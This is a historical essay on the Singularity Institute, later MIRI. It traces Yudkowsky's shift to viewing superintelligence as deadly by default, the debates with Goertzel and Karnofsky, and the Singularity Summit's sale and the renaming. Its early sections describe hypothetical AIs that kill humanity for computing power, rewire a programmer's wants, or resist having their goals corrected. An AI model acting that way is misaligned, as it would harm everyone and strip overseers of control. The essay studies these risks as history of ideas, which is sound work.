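*Creating Friendly AI* also contains a good example of a harmless-sounding goal, which Yudkowsky attributed to an imaginary sceptic. Mathematicians ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI scores each plan only by its chance of finding a proof or a refutation. It might estimate that chance at 60% with the computers in its laboratory, 90% with every computer on Earth, and 99% if it turns the whole solar system into computers, including the Earth and everyone on it. People would try to prevent this, so a plan that kills them early scores higher than one that does not, and nothing in the scoring counts against killing them. The AI picks the plan with the highest score and everybody dies, although it hates no one and may know perfectly well what the mathematicians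 wanted. A less intelligent machine would have been safer, because it could not have turned the solar system into computers.

Yudkowsky answered in 2001 that the story frightens us only because we all recognise the outcome as unfriendly, so the solution is to build an AI that fully understands what we understand. But understanding is not enough, since a fraudster may understand the victim's wishes better than the victim's own family does. The AI's understanding also has to determine what it is trying to achieve, and that will happen only if somebody has designed U that way.

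The obvious fixes have their own problems. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considered telling an AI "Do what I want". Suppose the AI scores the world by multiplying how strongly its programmer wants something by how much of that thing exists. If the programmer wants one cure for a disease with a strength of 10, supplying it earns 10 points. But the goal doesn't require leaving the programmer's wants unchanged, so the AI could score far higher by changing his brain to make him want grains of sand. Even if he wanted them with a strength of only 1, every grain on every beach would earn a point.

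The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed having machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered, in a reply quoted in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, that a machine better than humans at recognising expressions would "certainly not be fooled" by these. This is a fair point against the smiley-face example. But the machine would be searching everything it could build for whatever scored highest, and good performance on real human faces is weak evidence about how it would score objects nobody has ever seen.

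Bostrom later called the general claim the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals are independent of each other. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both in theory and physically. This doesn't tell us which of them people will build. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can also object that a mind that reasons well about everything will reason well about morality, and so will see that suffering is bad. It may well see that, but Bostrom had asked in 1998 whether it would then care, and nothing in the machine described above makes it care. To reject the thesis, one has to claim that no sufficiently rational mind could recognise what is good and remain unmoved, which is a much stronger claim than that moral truth exists.

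### The missing premise, and the small target

Yudkowsky's argument for speed had depended on that stronger claim, because the argument's second premise was that a superintelligence would find out which goals are right and act on them. He later said his mistake was assuming that every possible mind could be persuaded of what is right. Without the second premise, the outcome depends on the goal somebody gives the machine, and building a superintelligence as fast as possible may be the quickest way to kill everyone.

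A superintelligence could still have good goals even if intelligence does not guarantee them. To conclude that it would be deadly by default, one must also believe that nearly all the goals programmers are likely to install would be disastrous when pursued to the limit, and that by then nobody will be able to stop the machine.

A toy calculation shows how a small omission might be enough to cause disaster. Suppose the value of a life is x × y, where x is comfort and y is freedom, and limited resources mean that x + y = 1. The best possible value is 0.25, from an even split. Now suppose the programmers leave freedom out, so that the AI maximises x alone. A weak AI that can only raise x to 0.6 reduces the value of life to 0.24, and nobody notices. A stronger one that raises x to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09, and one with complete control sets x to 1, which reduces it to zero. All three AIs have the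 same error, but tests on the weakest would hardly reveal it.

The result depends on multiplying x and y. If the value of life were x + y, the AI could neglect freedom entirely and nothing would be lost, since the total would always be 1. So the argument assumes that losing one important part of what humans value can ruin the whole.

This also explains why Yudkowsky stopped seeing mistakes as small risks. In 2001 he had relied on the AI to want to correct its programmers' errors. But that wish is part of the goal that the programmers have to get right, and if they get it wrong, the AI has no reason to help them fix it.

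In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that the final realisation came in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone for nothing. Roughly, it would have turned everything it could reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run. He refused to tell himself that he had nearly destroyed the world, because that would have been flattering, or to excuse himself because he had never had any code to run. He compared what he had proposed to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his head. He decided to stop, and to admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI, though he thought he would lose a lot of status among AI researchers as a result.

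Yudkowsky had justified going ahead partly by saying that rivals would be less careful. He now thought the comparison was irrelevant, because even the best available project could kill everyone. A commenter on the post, whom another commenter addressed as Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, doubted that the careful approach was practical. He wrote that working on friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful project would not be first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting to a bad outcome sooner. That is a decisive objection to a project that is sure to fail, but a weaker one if a project has a 30% chance of making a safe AI and its rival has a 10% chance, because then it matters a lot which one wins.

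### Checking the story against what he published at the time

Yudkowsky gave this account of his change of mind six years later, and people tend to embellish such stories over time. He warned that he was not sure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. He also said that he could not stand to read his old writing.

*Creating Friendly AI* supports much of this account. It argues at length against regulation and relinquishment, and it shows the hurry and confidence that the account describes. The account oversimplifies other points.

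According to Yudkowsky's 2008 account, his early plans assumed that "AI can't be dangerous, unlike other technologies". But his 1998 posts show that he had considered human extinction and was willing to accept it if a superintelligence chose it. His old position was therefore worse than he later remembered, and the premise he abandoned was more important, because it had made the deaths acceptable to him.

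He also left his critics out of the memoir. He writes that it occurred to him in 2000 that people might want to live even if life had no meaning. But Fabulich had made almost the same objection to him in 1999, and Bostrom had told him in 1998 that an intelligent mind might not be motivated to do good. Yudkowsky may have forgotten, or may have taken the objection seriously only once he had his own reason to consider it.

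Yudkowsky had also already published part of his insight about steering the future. In 2001 he defined goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that "leads the world towards a particular state", and gave a thermostat as an example. He also argued that AIs would not become selfish, because selfishness is a complicated product of evolution and would not appear in source code by itself. The same argument applies to kindness, which is also a complicated product of evolution. So by 2001 he had most of the ideas behind his later conclusion, but was using them mainly to argue that people's fears about AI were mistaken. He partly admits this in the memoir, where he says that achieving goals and squeezing the future look like the same idea only in hindsight.

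The date of late 2002 is harder to confirm. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted Yudkowsky writing on 9 December 2002 that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He offered them his ideas if anyone would put up at least $100 million a year. This is consistent with him having doubts about AI, but as the commenter said, it is hard to tell whether he wrote it before or after the realisation.

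By the end of 2004, Yudkowsky clearly believed that a superintelligence would be deadly by default. In the mailing-list post in which he disowned the idea that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent, he replied to someone who wanted a way to tell investors what AI was likely to do: "Turn the solar system into paperclips." He now thought that making an AI friendly was harder than making an AI. He wished he could still throw "cool-seeming algorithms" at the problem, but he had to use only methods whose workings he understood. He was still trying to build a Friendly AI, because he thought somebody had to do it before somebody else hacked together a program that improved itself out of control, but he had stopped rushing to write code.

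The same post gives a different explanation of his old mistake. His parents and other people had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and in arguing against it he had convinced himself of a view that was false of AIs. In 2008 he blamed his childhood love of technology instead, and both explanations may be true.

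### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If nearly any mistake in the goal is fatal, somebody has to say what the goal should be. In 2001 Yudkowsky had favoured "volition-based Friendliness", in which an AI tries to fulfil people's requests and to prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration. This would let individuals decide what is good. But people ask for things they would not want if they knew more.

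In 2004 he proposed a more ambitious answer in the essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". If you ask for box A because you think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense you want box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to make this kind of correction for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

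The essay keeps part of Yudkowsky's teenage plan, in that a machine cleverer than us still finds out what we ought to want. In 1996 he thought the answer would hold for every mind, so any superintelligence might find it. By 2004 he saw it as a fact about human minds, which a superintelligence would look for only if its makers had told it to. He also hoped that a procedure that favoured nobody's values in particular would give people no reason to fight over who built the AI. His worry about such fights had first led him to work on a backup morality.

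The difficulties were severe. People's wishes might not converge however much they learned, and different ways of extrapolating those wishes might give different answers. Nobody knew how to turn phrases like "the people we wished we were" into a program. Bostrom's 1998 safeguard, a clause allowing humans to overrule the machine by vote, was cruder, but it gave living people a say after the machine was running.

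### Bostrom, who did not need to convert

Bostrom shared the early hope and never had to renounce it. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and argued with Yudkowsky about building moral drives into a superintelligence. In a 2002 paper he defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. Yudkowsky had already cited the paper in *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study such questions.

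His essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) shows most clearly how the hope and the fear fit together. If our descendants could settle the galaxies, every year of delay would mean an enormous number of lives never lived. But reducing the risk of losing everything matters far more than hurrying, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Even if we count just one billion, lowering that risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years of delay. In the earlier calculation, which counted only people alive in 1998, a percentage point was worth about one year.

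A transhumanist can become cautious without becoming disillusioned, because the better the future could be, the more extinction would destroy and the more time it is worth spending to prevent it. This reasoning only holds for people who care about future generations as well as their own chance of living to see the singularity. Someone who mainly wants to be saved from dying has a reason to risk extinction to reach the singularity sooner.

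### Goertzel's dissent

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had explained the Extropians' name, once called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years. In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog, and he became the institute's director of research, though he said OpenCog was the only research he ever directed there. The institute later dropped OpenCog, and he gave up the title. In October 2010 he published his reasons for disagreeing with his former colleagues.

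What provoked him was the response to a blog post about his own work. People influenced by the institute told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that he would not kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure an AI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, described the idea as the belief that building advanced AI without a design for provably safe AI would very probably end the human race. He had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself:

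1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly develop into something with no respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", or very fast intelligence explosion, is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless the AI was provably friendly to begin with, a hard takeoff would probably produce one that did not respect humans' right to exist.

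He found the first of these plausible but was not convinced, because great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other minds. In any case, nobody builds an AI by choosing a mind at random.

Goertzel thought human values were robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. Defenders of the institute's view answered that they worried less about roughly human values drifting than about programmers failing to put them into a machine in the first place. This is a good answer, because all the variety Goertzel pointed to occurred in human brains, which have a great deal in common. But it does not settle how close to human values an AI's values must be. If human values combine more like x + y than x × y, so that a missing one doesn't cancel the rest, an AI with most of them might be perfectly good to live with.

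The disagreement about takeoff matters most. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that level. Yudkowsky had argued in 2004 that an AI might cross the threshold for a hard takeoff while it was still less capable than a human, leaving people no period in which to study it at leisure. Neither had much evidence, but Goertzel's whole plan depended on his being right. He wanted to build artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone and keep dangerous technology in check. People normally learn to make things safe this way,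 and it works if the early mistakes are small.

Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AI was possible. He argued that a proof would depend on our current physics, which might turn out to be wrong, and could not rule out possibilities such as aliens who were waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before eating us. He also thought that "Friendliness" was too vague to state mathematically, and that any intelligence running on realistic hardware would probably be somewhat unpredictable. He called Coherent Extrapolated Volition a great idea for science fiction but "incredibly infeasible". The institute agreed that nobody could guarantee the outcome of an AI's actions, and hoped instead to guarantee what the AI would be trying to do. That narrower aim avoids the objection about aliens but doesn't solve the problem of vagueness, because a proof that an AI will pursue a goal is little use if nobody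 can write down the right goal.

Goertzel also complained that his opponents had shown only that something terrible was possible, not that it was likely. Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on the builders. In his post on the decision to stop, he compared going ahead to stepping on ground that might be mined, and said only a rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Goertzel did not think waiting was safe either, because people die every day, other dangerous technologies were advancing, and nobody would halt progress voluntarily. He thought advanced AI might be humanity's best hope of surviving the century. To the commenter who had accused him of a holocaust, he suggested that anyone who held back beneficial AI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma".

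This is very close to Yudkowsky's case for speed ten years earlier, including the mention of grandparents. Goertzel did not need to assume that a superintelligence is bound to be good, because he expected to learn by experiment how to make it good. So a person could give up that assumption and still want to hurry, as long as they believed there would be time to learn from mistakes.

Both sides had also kept the hopes they started with. In January 2012 the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a public debate with Goertzel by listing what they agreed on. The list in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, includes near the top the claims that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can prevent it, and that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines.

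## 2006 to 2013: The Singularity Summit, its sale, and the Singularity Institute's new name

By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would be deadly by default, but the organisation he had co-founded kept "Singularity" in its name for another eight years. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. It sold the conference in December 2012 and renamed itself in January 2013. These changes look like a deliberate break with singularitarianism, but whether they were depends on who proposed each one and when.

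### A conference with Kurzweil and Thiel

Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, began supporting the institute in the winter of 2005 to 2006 by offering to match donations up to $100,000. Donors gave enough to claim the whole sum, according to Timelines, and in February 2006 Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors. He remained an important funder until 2015, though he later attacked AI safety. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists his foundation among the ten donors who have given at least $500,000.

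The first Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The institute founded the Summit with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. Judging by the titles in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, most speakers discussed the singularity itself, and several had doubts or worries about it. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risk. Max More, the Extropians' founder, asked whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom". Cory Doctorow, who later co-wrote *The Rapture of the Nerds*, asked whether to expect a singularity or a dark age.

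The institute continued to invite critics. In 2008 Kurzweil debated the science writer John Horgan and Glenn Zorpette, an editor at *IEEE Spectrum*, which had published "Waiting for the Rapture" a few months earlier. The institute also invited optimists such as Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 talk was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", which would have put the singularity in 2016.

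Over the years the programme broadened to include many subjects of interest to a technically minded audience. In 2010 the magician James Randi spoke about scientific consensus, and the parrot researcher Irene Pepperberg spoke about nonhuman intelligence. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen presented "The Great Stagnation", his thesis that technological progress had slowed down, which is roughly the opposite of Kurzweil's. In 2012 Steven Pinker spoke about the history of violence. MIRI lists 17 sessions for that year, and only one title, Luke Muehlhauser's "The Singularity, Promise and Peril", clearly refers to the danger.

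The Summit also continued to include talks about escaping death, which provided plenty of evidence for the salvation critique. In 2009 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, compared the singularity with the "Methuselarity", his term for the point at which medicine can postpone ageing indefinitely. Goertzel spoke on "AI against aging" in 2010, and in 2011 Dmitry Itskov, a Russian businessman, presented a project called "Immortality 2045".

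The Singularity Summit charged for admission, at least in its later years. The early Summits brought in press coverage but not much money, according to *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), an announcement for the Singularity Institute's blog readers, so the institute charged for registration that year. By August 2012 a two-day ticket cost $635, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The Summit regularly drew more than 800 people.

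Some of the institute's own supporters thought the Summit was a strange thing for it to run. Joshua Fox, one of the institute's research associates, argued in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that the Summit "was always off-topic". He noted that speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and that the institute's own representatives often strayed into subjects such as rationality and the scientific process. He saw the conference mainly as publicity, since well-known people made the institute look serious by appearing, whether or not they shared its views. A donor replied that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the institute.

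That complaint is only partly fair. If only believers had spoken, the conference would have looked much more like the sect that critics described. But the institute was putting much effort into an event that visitors could leave without learning that its hosts expected superintelligence to kill everyone by default.

### Did DeepMind's founders meet Thiel there?

According to a widely repeated account, the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, met Thiel through the Summit, and he became one of their first investors. MIRI's list of talks supports part of this account. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the San Francisco Summit in August 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis proposed combining neuroscience with machine learning as "a new approach to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle any intellectual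 task a person can). Legg gave a talk on measuring intelligence and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

Thiel is not on the list of speakers for 2010, though he spoke in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011. If the founders met him that weekend, they did so offstage, which the list can't confirm or rule out. The account is plausible, since Thiel was a founder of the conference and its largest patron and would have been easy to meet around it. If it is right, people who feared that advanced AI would kill everyone helped bring together the founders and the money for a company that set out to build it.

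### How the word came to mean Kurzweil's curves

When Yudkowsky and his co-founders named the institute in 2000, they could expect people who knew the word "singularity" to think of Vinge or Good. After 2005 most people thought of Kurzweil. Of the three versions, the institute's staff cared least about his, which was accelerating change. Most of them had no firm opinion on whether Moore's law would continue.

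In February 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, launched a second organisation named after the singularity, Singularity University. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported at the time that its purpose was to tackle "humanity's grand challenges". It taught executives and entrepreneurs about new technology. Fox thought this had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because Kurzweil wrote about a transformation of human life in the 2040s, while the university taught people about the next generation of gadgets. Yudkowsky called what it did "technoyay". Muehlhauser replied to Fox that the university would surely disagree with him, since it aimed to help people contribute to accelerating change, or at least benefit from it.

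By then people often confused the Singularity Institute with Singularity University, and journalists did so constantly. Fox had heard the university's graduates say they "were at Singularity" the week before, as one might say "at Harvard". One supporter of the institute reported that academics who found Kurzweil naive assumed the institute was responsible for his ideas too.

The institute had contributed to this confusion. Yudkowsky gave a talk on the three schools of thought about the singularity at the 2007 Summit, but on MIRI's list Kurzweil appears in all seven years and Yudkowsky in only five. Kurzweil was also nominally on the institute's board of directors from about 2007 to 2010. Muehlhauser, who had looked at the minutes, told Fox that there had been a miscommunication with the executive director of the time, and that Kurzweil did not know he was a member for most of that period.

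Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011. In 2012 he asked LessWrong readers to suggest a new name for the institute. To explain why, he described a potential supporter who had found the institute's website and sent its short summary of its case to an AI researcher, asking whether to take it seriously. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and Muehlhauser suspected that the researcher had not read it. Muehlhauser also had a friend in Britain who avoided the word when discussing AI risk, because people there associated it with Kurzweil and thought it slightly mad.

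Muehlhauser could not tell how often this happened. He wrote that perhaps the institute should drop the word if it was keeping away the people the institute most wanted to reach. He added that a change within the next year was very unlikely and that the idea was not originally his.

His readers were fond of the old name but mostly agreed with him. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name alone. Another pointed out that explaining the difference between the kinds of singularity only makes things worse, because outsiders hear it as a doctrinal quarrel among people obsessed with technology curves. The salvation critique presents the same difficulty, since someone who already thinks of a movement as a religion will hear any careful distinction as theology.

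Several readers objected. One asked whether a single anecdote justified such an expensive and risky step. Another thought the researcher might have read the summary after all, because its description of AI "snowballing" past a certain threshold could easily remind someone of an exponential curve. A third suggested splitting the organisation, with the Singularity Institute keeping the Summit and a new body working on AI risk. This is close to what happened, except that the Summit went to someone else.

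The suggestions included the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute and AI Impacts Research. The first was especially popular, though some readers thought "safety" sounded juvenile or reminded people of Hollywood robots, and others warned against "Friendly" because nobody outside the field would recognise it as a technical term. (Other people later founded organisations called the Center for AI Safety and AI Impacts.)

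### Karnofsky's critique

The institute also had a credibility problem that a new name could not fix. GiveWell (2010), an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, had reported in June 2010 that it did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" from AI, called it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, and encouraged interested readers to attend that year's Summit.

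GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky kept looking into the institute, and in May and June 2011 he corresponded about it with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype developer and one of the institute's main donors. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took part in their first phone call. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute.

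Karnofsky's best-known argument was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool AI works out the best plan and shows it to a person, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. An agent carries out the plan itself. In the Riemann hypothesis story from *Creating Friendly AI*, a tool would have displayed its plan to turn the solar system into computers, and the mathematicians would have rejected it. The argument is weaker for plans too complicated for anyone to check, and someone in a hurry could let the tool carry out its own plans. Karnofsky also doubted, based on the institute's record so far, that its staff were right for such an important job.

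None of this had anything to do with Kurzweil. But the institute's best-known achievement was a conference, so it had little to offer a critic who asked about its research. Within a few months, it had decided to become mainly a research organisation. MIRI did not mention Karnofsky when it explained that decision, so his influence on it is a guess.

### The sale

In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute still intended to keep running the Summit, find corporate sponsors and perhaps hold Summits abroad, for example in Australia. The conference was "beginning to yield a profit" and reached more people every year.

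Singularity University approached the institute about buying the Singularity Summit in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The institute did not decide to negotiate until mid-2012, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

In those same months the institute was still promoting itself with the word "singularity". It had acquired the web address singularity.org by July 2011, and in June 2012 it moved its website there from the less memorable singinst.org. It then launched a redesigned site at the new address and a volunteers' site called SingularityVolunteers.org. In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser thanked supporters for their help "as we work toward a positive Singularity". The institute's last Summit took place in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October.

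On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org address. The institute would choose a new name and continue to co-produce the Summit in some later years. The university planned a larger Summit organised around the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design as well as AI. In the press release Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, and that the institute wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

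The institute sent its donors a more excited message on the same day. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) says that the institute had concentrated on building a movement for twelve years, and that it was now time to say "Mission Accomplished", or at least accomplished "Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute had already handed its courses in clear thinking to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, and with the Summit sold too, research was nearly all that remained. Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund to pay researchers working on Friendly AI, so the institute still needed donations for its running costs.

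The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) shows the kind of research it wanted to do. In November four people, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had spent a week at its Berkeley office working on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI, partly to find out whether such problems were tractable and how large a team should be. They thought they had enough for one to three papers. The institute had also awarded Bill Hibbard a $1,000 prize for his paper "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", and he had become one of its research associates. Yudkowsky had once used the example of molecular smiley faces to attack Hibbard's idea of training machines to value human happiness.

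On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI explained that it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It had chosen the name after "much discussion and market research". Researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's activities can change while its name stays the same. MIRI therefore wanted a name as bland as a university department's, and gave the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute as examples.

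Fox liked the new name because it dropped both "singularity" and "artificial intelligence", which he considered embarrassing terms. "Artificial intelligence" had had a bad reputation in the software industry since funding and interest collapsed in the early 1990s, and he had worked at a software company where people avoided the term even among themselves. But he wondered whether the new name was too broad, since it would equally suit a group rushing to build machine intelligence and one trying to prevent a disaster.

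### The price, and what became of the Summit

Neither side published a price, and the institute's tax filings do not list one. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows no income from selling assets in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, but does not identify the assets. Since the deal closed in December 2012, the 2012 amount may well be from the Summit's sale, and the 2013 amount could be a further payment, which would make the total $698,130. But the same line shows a loss of $129,329 in 2014, after the Summit had been sold, so it must sometimes cover other assets, and the 2013 amount may be unrelated to the Summit.

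The institute needed the money from the sale, whatever the sum was. It ended 2012 with a surplus of $319,847, but would have had a deficit of $12,477 without the income from asset sales. The Summit had also been bringing in money every year. Income from the institute's own programmes, probably mostly Summit tickets, fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013. Spending fell by far more, from $1.31 million to $0.70 million, though part of that must be because the rationality courses had left the institute. Donations rose by about a third, so losing the famous name doesn't seem to have put donors off.

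Singularity University held no Summit in 2013 and had not scheduled another when MIRI reviewed the year. According to Timelines, it never continued the conference in its original form. Some of the Summit's character passed to EA Global, the conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Amy Willey Labenz, who had organised the last three Summits, later organised several EA Global conferences.

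### Was it deliberate distancing?

The institute does not seem to have been trying to break with the singularity. It planned to expand the Summit in 2011 and moved its website to singularity.org in 2012. Singularity University made the offer to buy the Summit, and the sale required the institute to change its name. MIRI also stated in its review of 2013 that it would have kept running the Summit if Singularity University had not bought it. This statement is more believable because it was inconvenient for MIRI, which now wanted to look like a university department.

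Muehlhauser's request for names is the best evidence on the other side, because he gave reasons for dropping the word "singularity" that had nothing to do with a sale. But he wrote after Singularity University had first approached the institute, and possibly during the negotiations, so he may already have suspected that the institute would have to give up its name. He said a change within the year was very unlikely, which suggests that he did not expect one so soon, unless he was being discreet.

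The market research is weaker evidence than it looks. By the time of the announcement, the institute had to give up its old name anyway, and the research helped it choose a new one. MIRI reported that researchers disliked any name that sounded narrow or partisan. That objection would apply as much to "Center for AI Safety", the favourite of many LessWrong readers, as to "Singularity Institute". The name MIRI chose suggests neither hope for the singularity nor fear of an AI catastrophe.

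The institute was also losing interest in the people who came to hear about the singularity. In its review of 2013, MIRI recalled that Yudkowsky had spent the early years appealing directly to people interested in future technology. When he explained why an intelligent machine need not have good goals, their replies were usually "akin to the output of a free association task". So he turned to writing about how to reason well, first in a long series of blog posts and then in a Harry Potter novel whose hero thinks like a scientist. By 2013, new donors and researchers had most often discovered MIRI's circle through the novel. MIRI concluded that it should spend less effort explaining its mission to the public and more on reaching people who wanted to think clearly and could then judge the argument for themselves.

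The institute chose this freely, and it amounts to moving away from an audience. The choice also fits the decision to accept an offer for the Summit, which had attracted the audience that MIRI no longer thought worth the trouble. MIRI still had ties to that audience, though. In 2013 Muehlhauser reviewed James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which describes MIRI's work, on Kurzweil's website, and a colleague reviewed it on Singularity Hub.

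In December 2012 the institute planned to publish an ebook by Muehlhauser called *Facing the Singularity*. It came out on 1 February 2013, two days after the institute announced its new name, as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. The agreement with Singularity University may have made the old title awkward, but "intelligence explosion" was also the name of the version of the singularity that Yudkowsky had always favoured. The change of title shows that MIRI was keeping Good's idea while giving up the word "singularity", which most people already associated with Kurzweil and which now belonged to him by contract.

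The institute also kept some of its earlier hope. In September 2012 it thanked its donors for helping to bring about "a positive Singularity". Its members were still singularitarians by Yudkowsky's definition of 2000, if the word "positive" is added to that definition.

### What the tax filings show about the institute's purpose

The institute's tax filings are a better guide to when its purpose changed. American charities state their purpose on an annual return called Form 990, and the institute changed its statement three times by 2013, according to Timelines.

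| Years covered | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to support research and a research community |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to support research, and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
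| From 2013 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

The first statement fits what the founders were saying at the time. In spring 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* described the institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI. The 2007 statement is longer and more careful, and it puts "safe" before everything else, but the institute would still build the AI.

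The 2010 statement is the first that does not commit the institute to building anything. It describes the institute's work as the theory of a safe AI and includes human survival as an aim for the first time. In the 2013 statement, the institute hopes to influence the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, whoever the creator might be. So the institute moved away from its founding purpose in two steps, the first under its old name and nearly three years before the sale.

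The statements show the latest date by which the institute had changed its purpose, but it may have done so much earlier. Yudkowsky decided to stop rushing ahead in 2002 by his own account, and by the end of 2004 at the latest, yet the institute's stated purpose in 2006 was still to "create" an AI. Charities often repeat the same wording from one return to the next.

MIRI described its history as more consistent than it was. When it announced its new name, it told supporters that its mission "remains the same" and quoted a sentence very like the new statement. This was a fair description of the previous month, since the press release about the sale had already described the institute's research in similar terms, but not of the previous thirteen years. The December 2012 newsletter went further, claiming that the institute had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was an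 existential risk. But in the institute's first months Yudkowsky had said its purpose was to build the superintelligence, and even *Creating Friendly AI* treated the dangers as manageable.

Some of the institute's older pages now use its new name. The donor appeal of 6 December 2012 refers to the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name the institute did not announce until the following month, although "SI", for Singularity Institute, remains in several places further down. The December newsletter still uses the old name throughout. The changes are probably routine updates after the renaming, but someone who read only the updated pages could easily think that a sober research institute had once happened to own a futurist conference.

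When the new name came out, one supporter recalled an old joke that the institute's full title should have been the Singularity Institute "for or against" Artificial Intelligence, depending on which seemed like a better idea at the time. The 2013 statement of purpose allows for both. The first three of its four tasks are research, raising awareness and giving advice. The fourth is for the institute itself to build a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals", "as necessary". MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024, still opens with the same sentence about a positive impact. The clause about building such an intelligence was still in the return for 2022, which is reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*.

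## 2013 to 2022: New words for the same concern, and growing pessimism

MIRI soon dropped the word "singularity" from its plans and reviews after changing its name in January 2013. The strategy it published that April uses the word only in proper names, such as the Singularity Summit, which it had just sold (MIRI, 2013). Its review of 2014 does not use the word at all.

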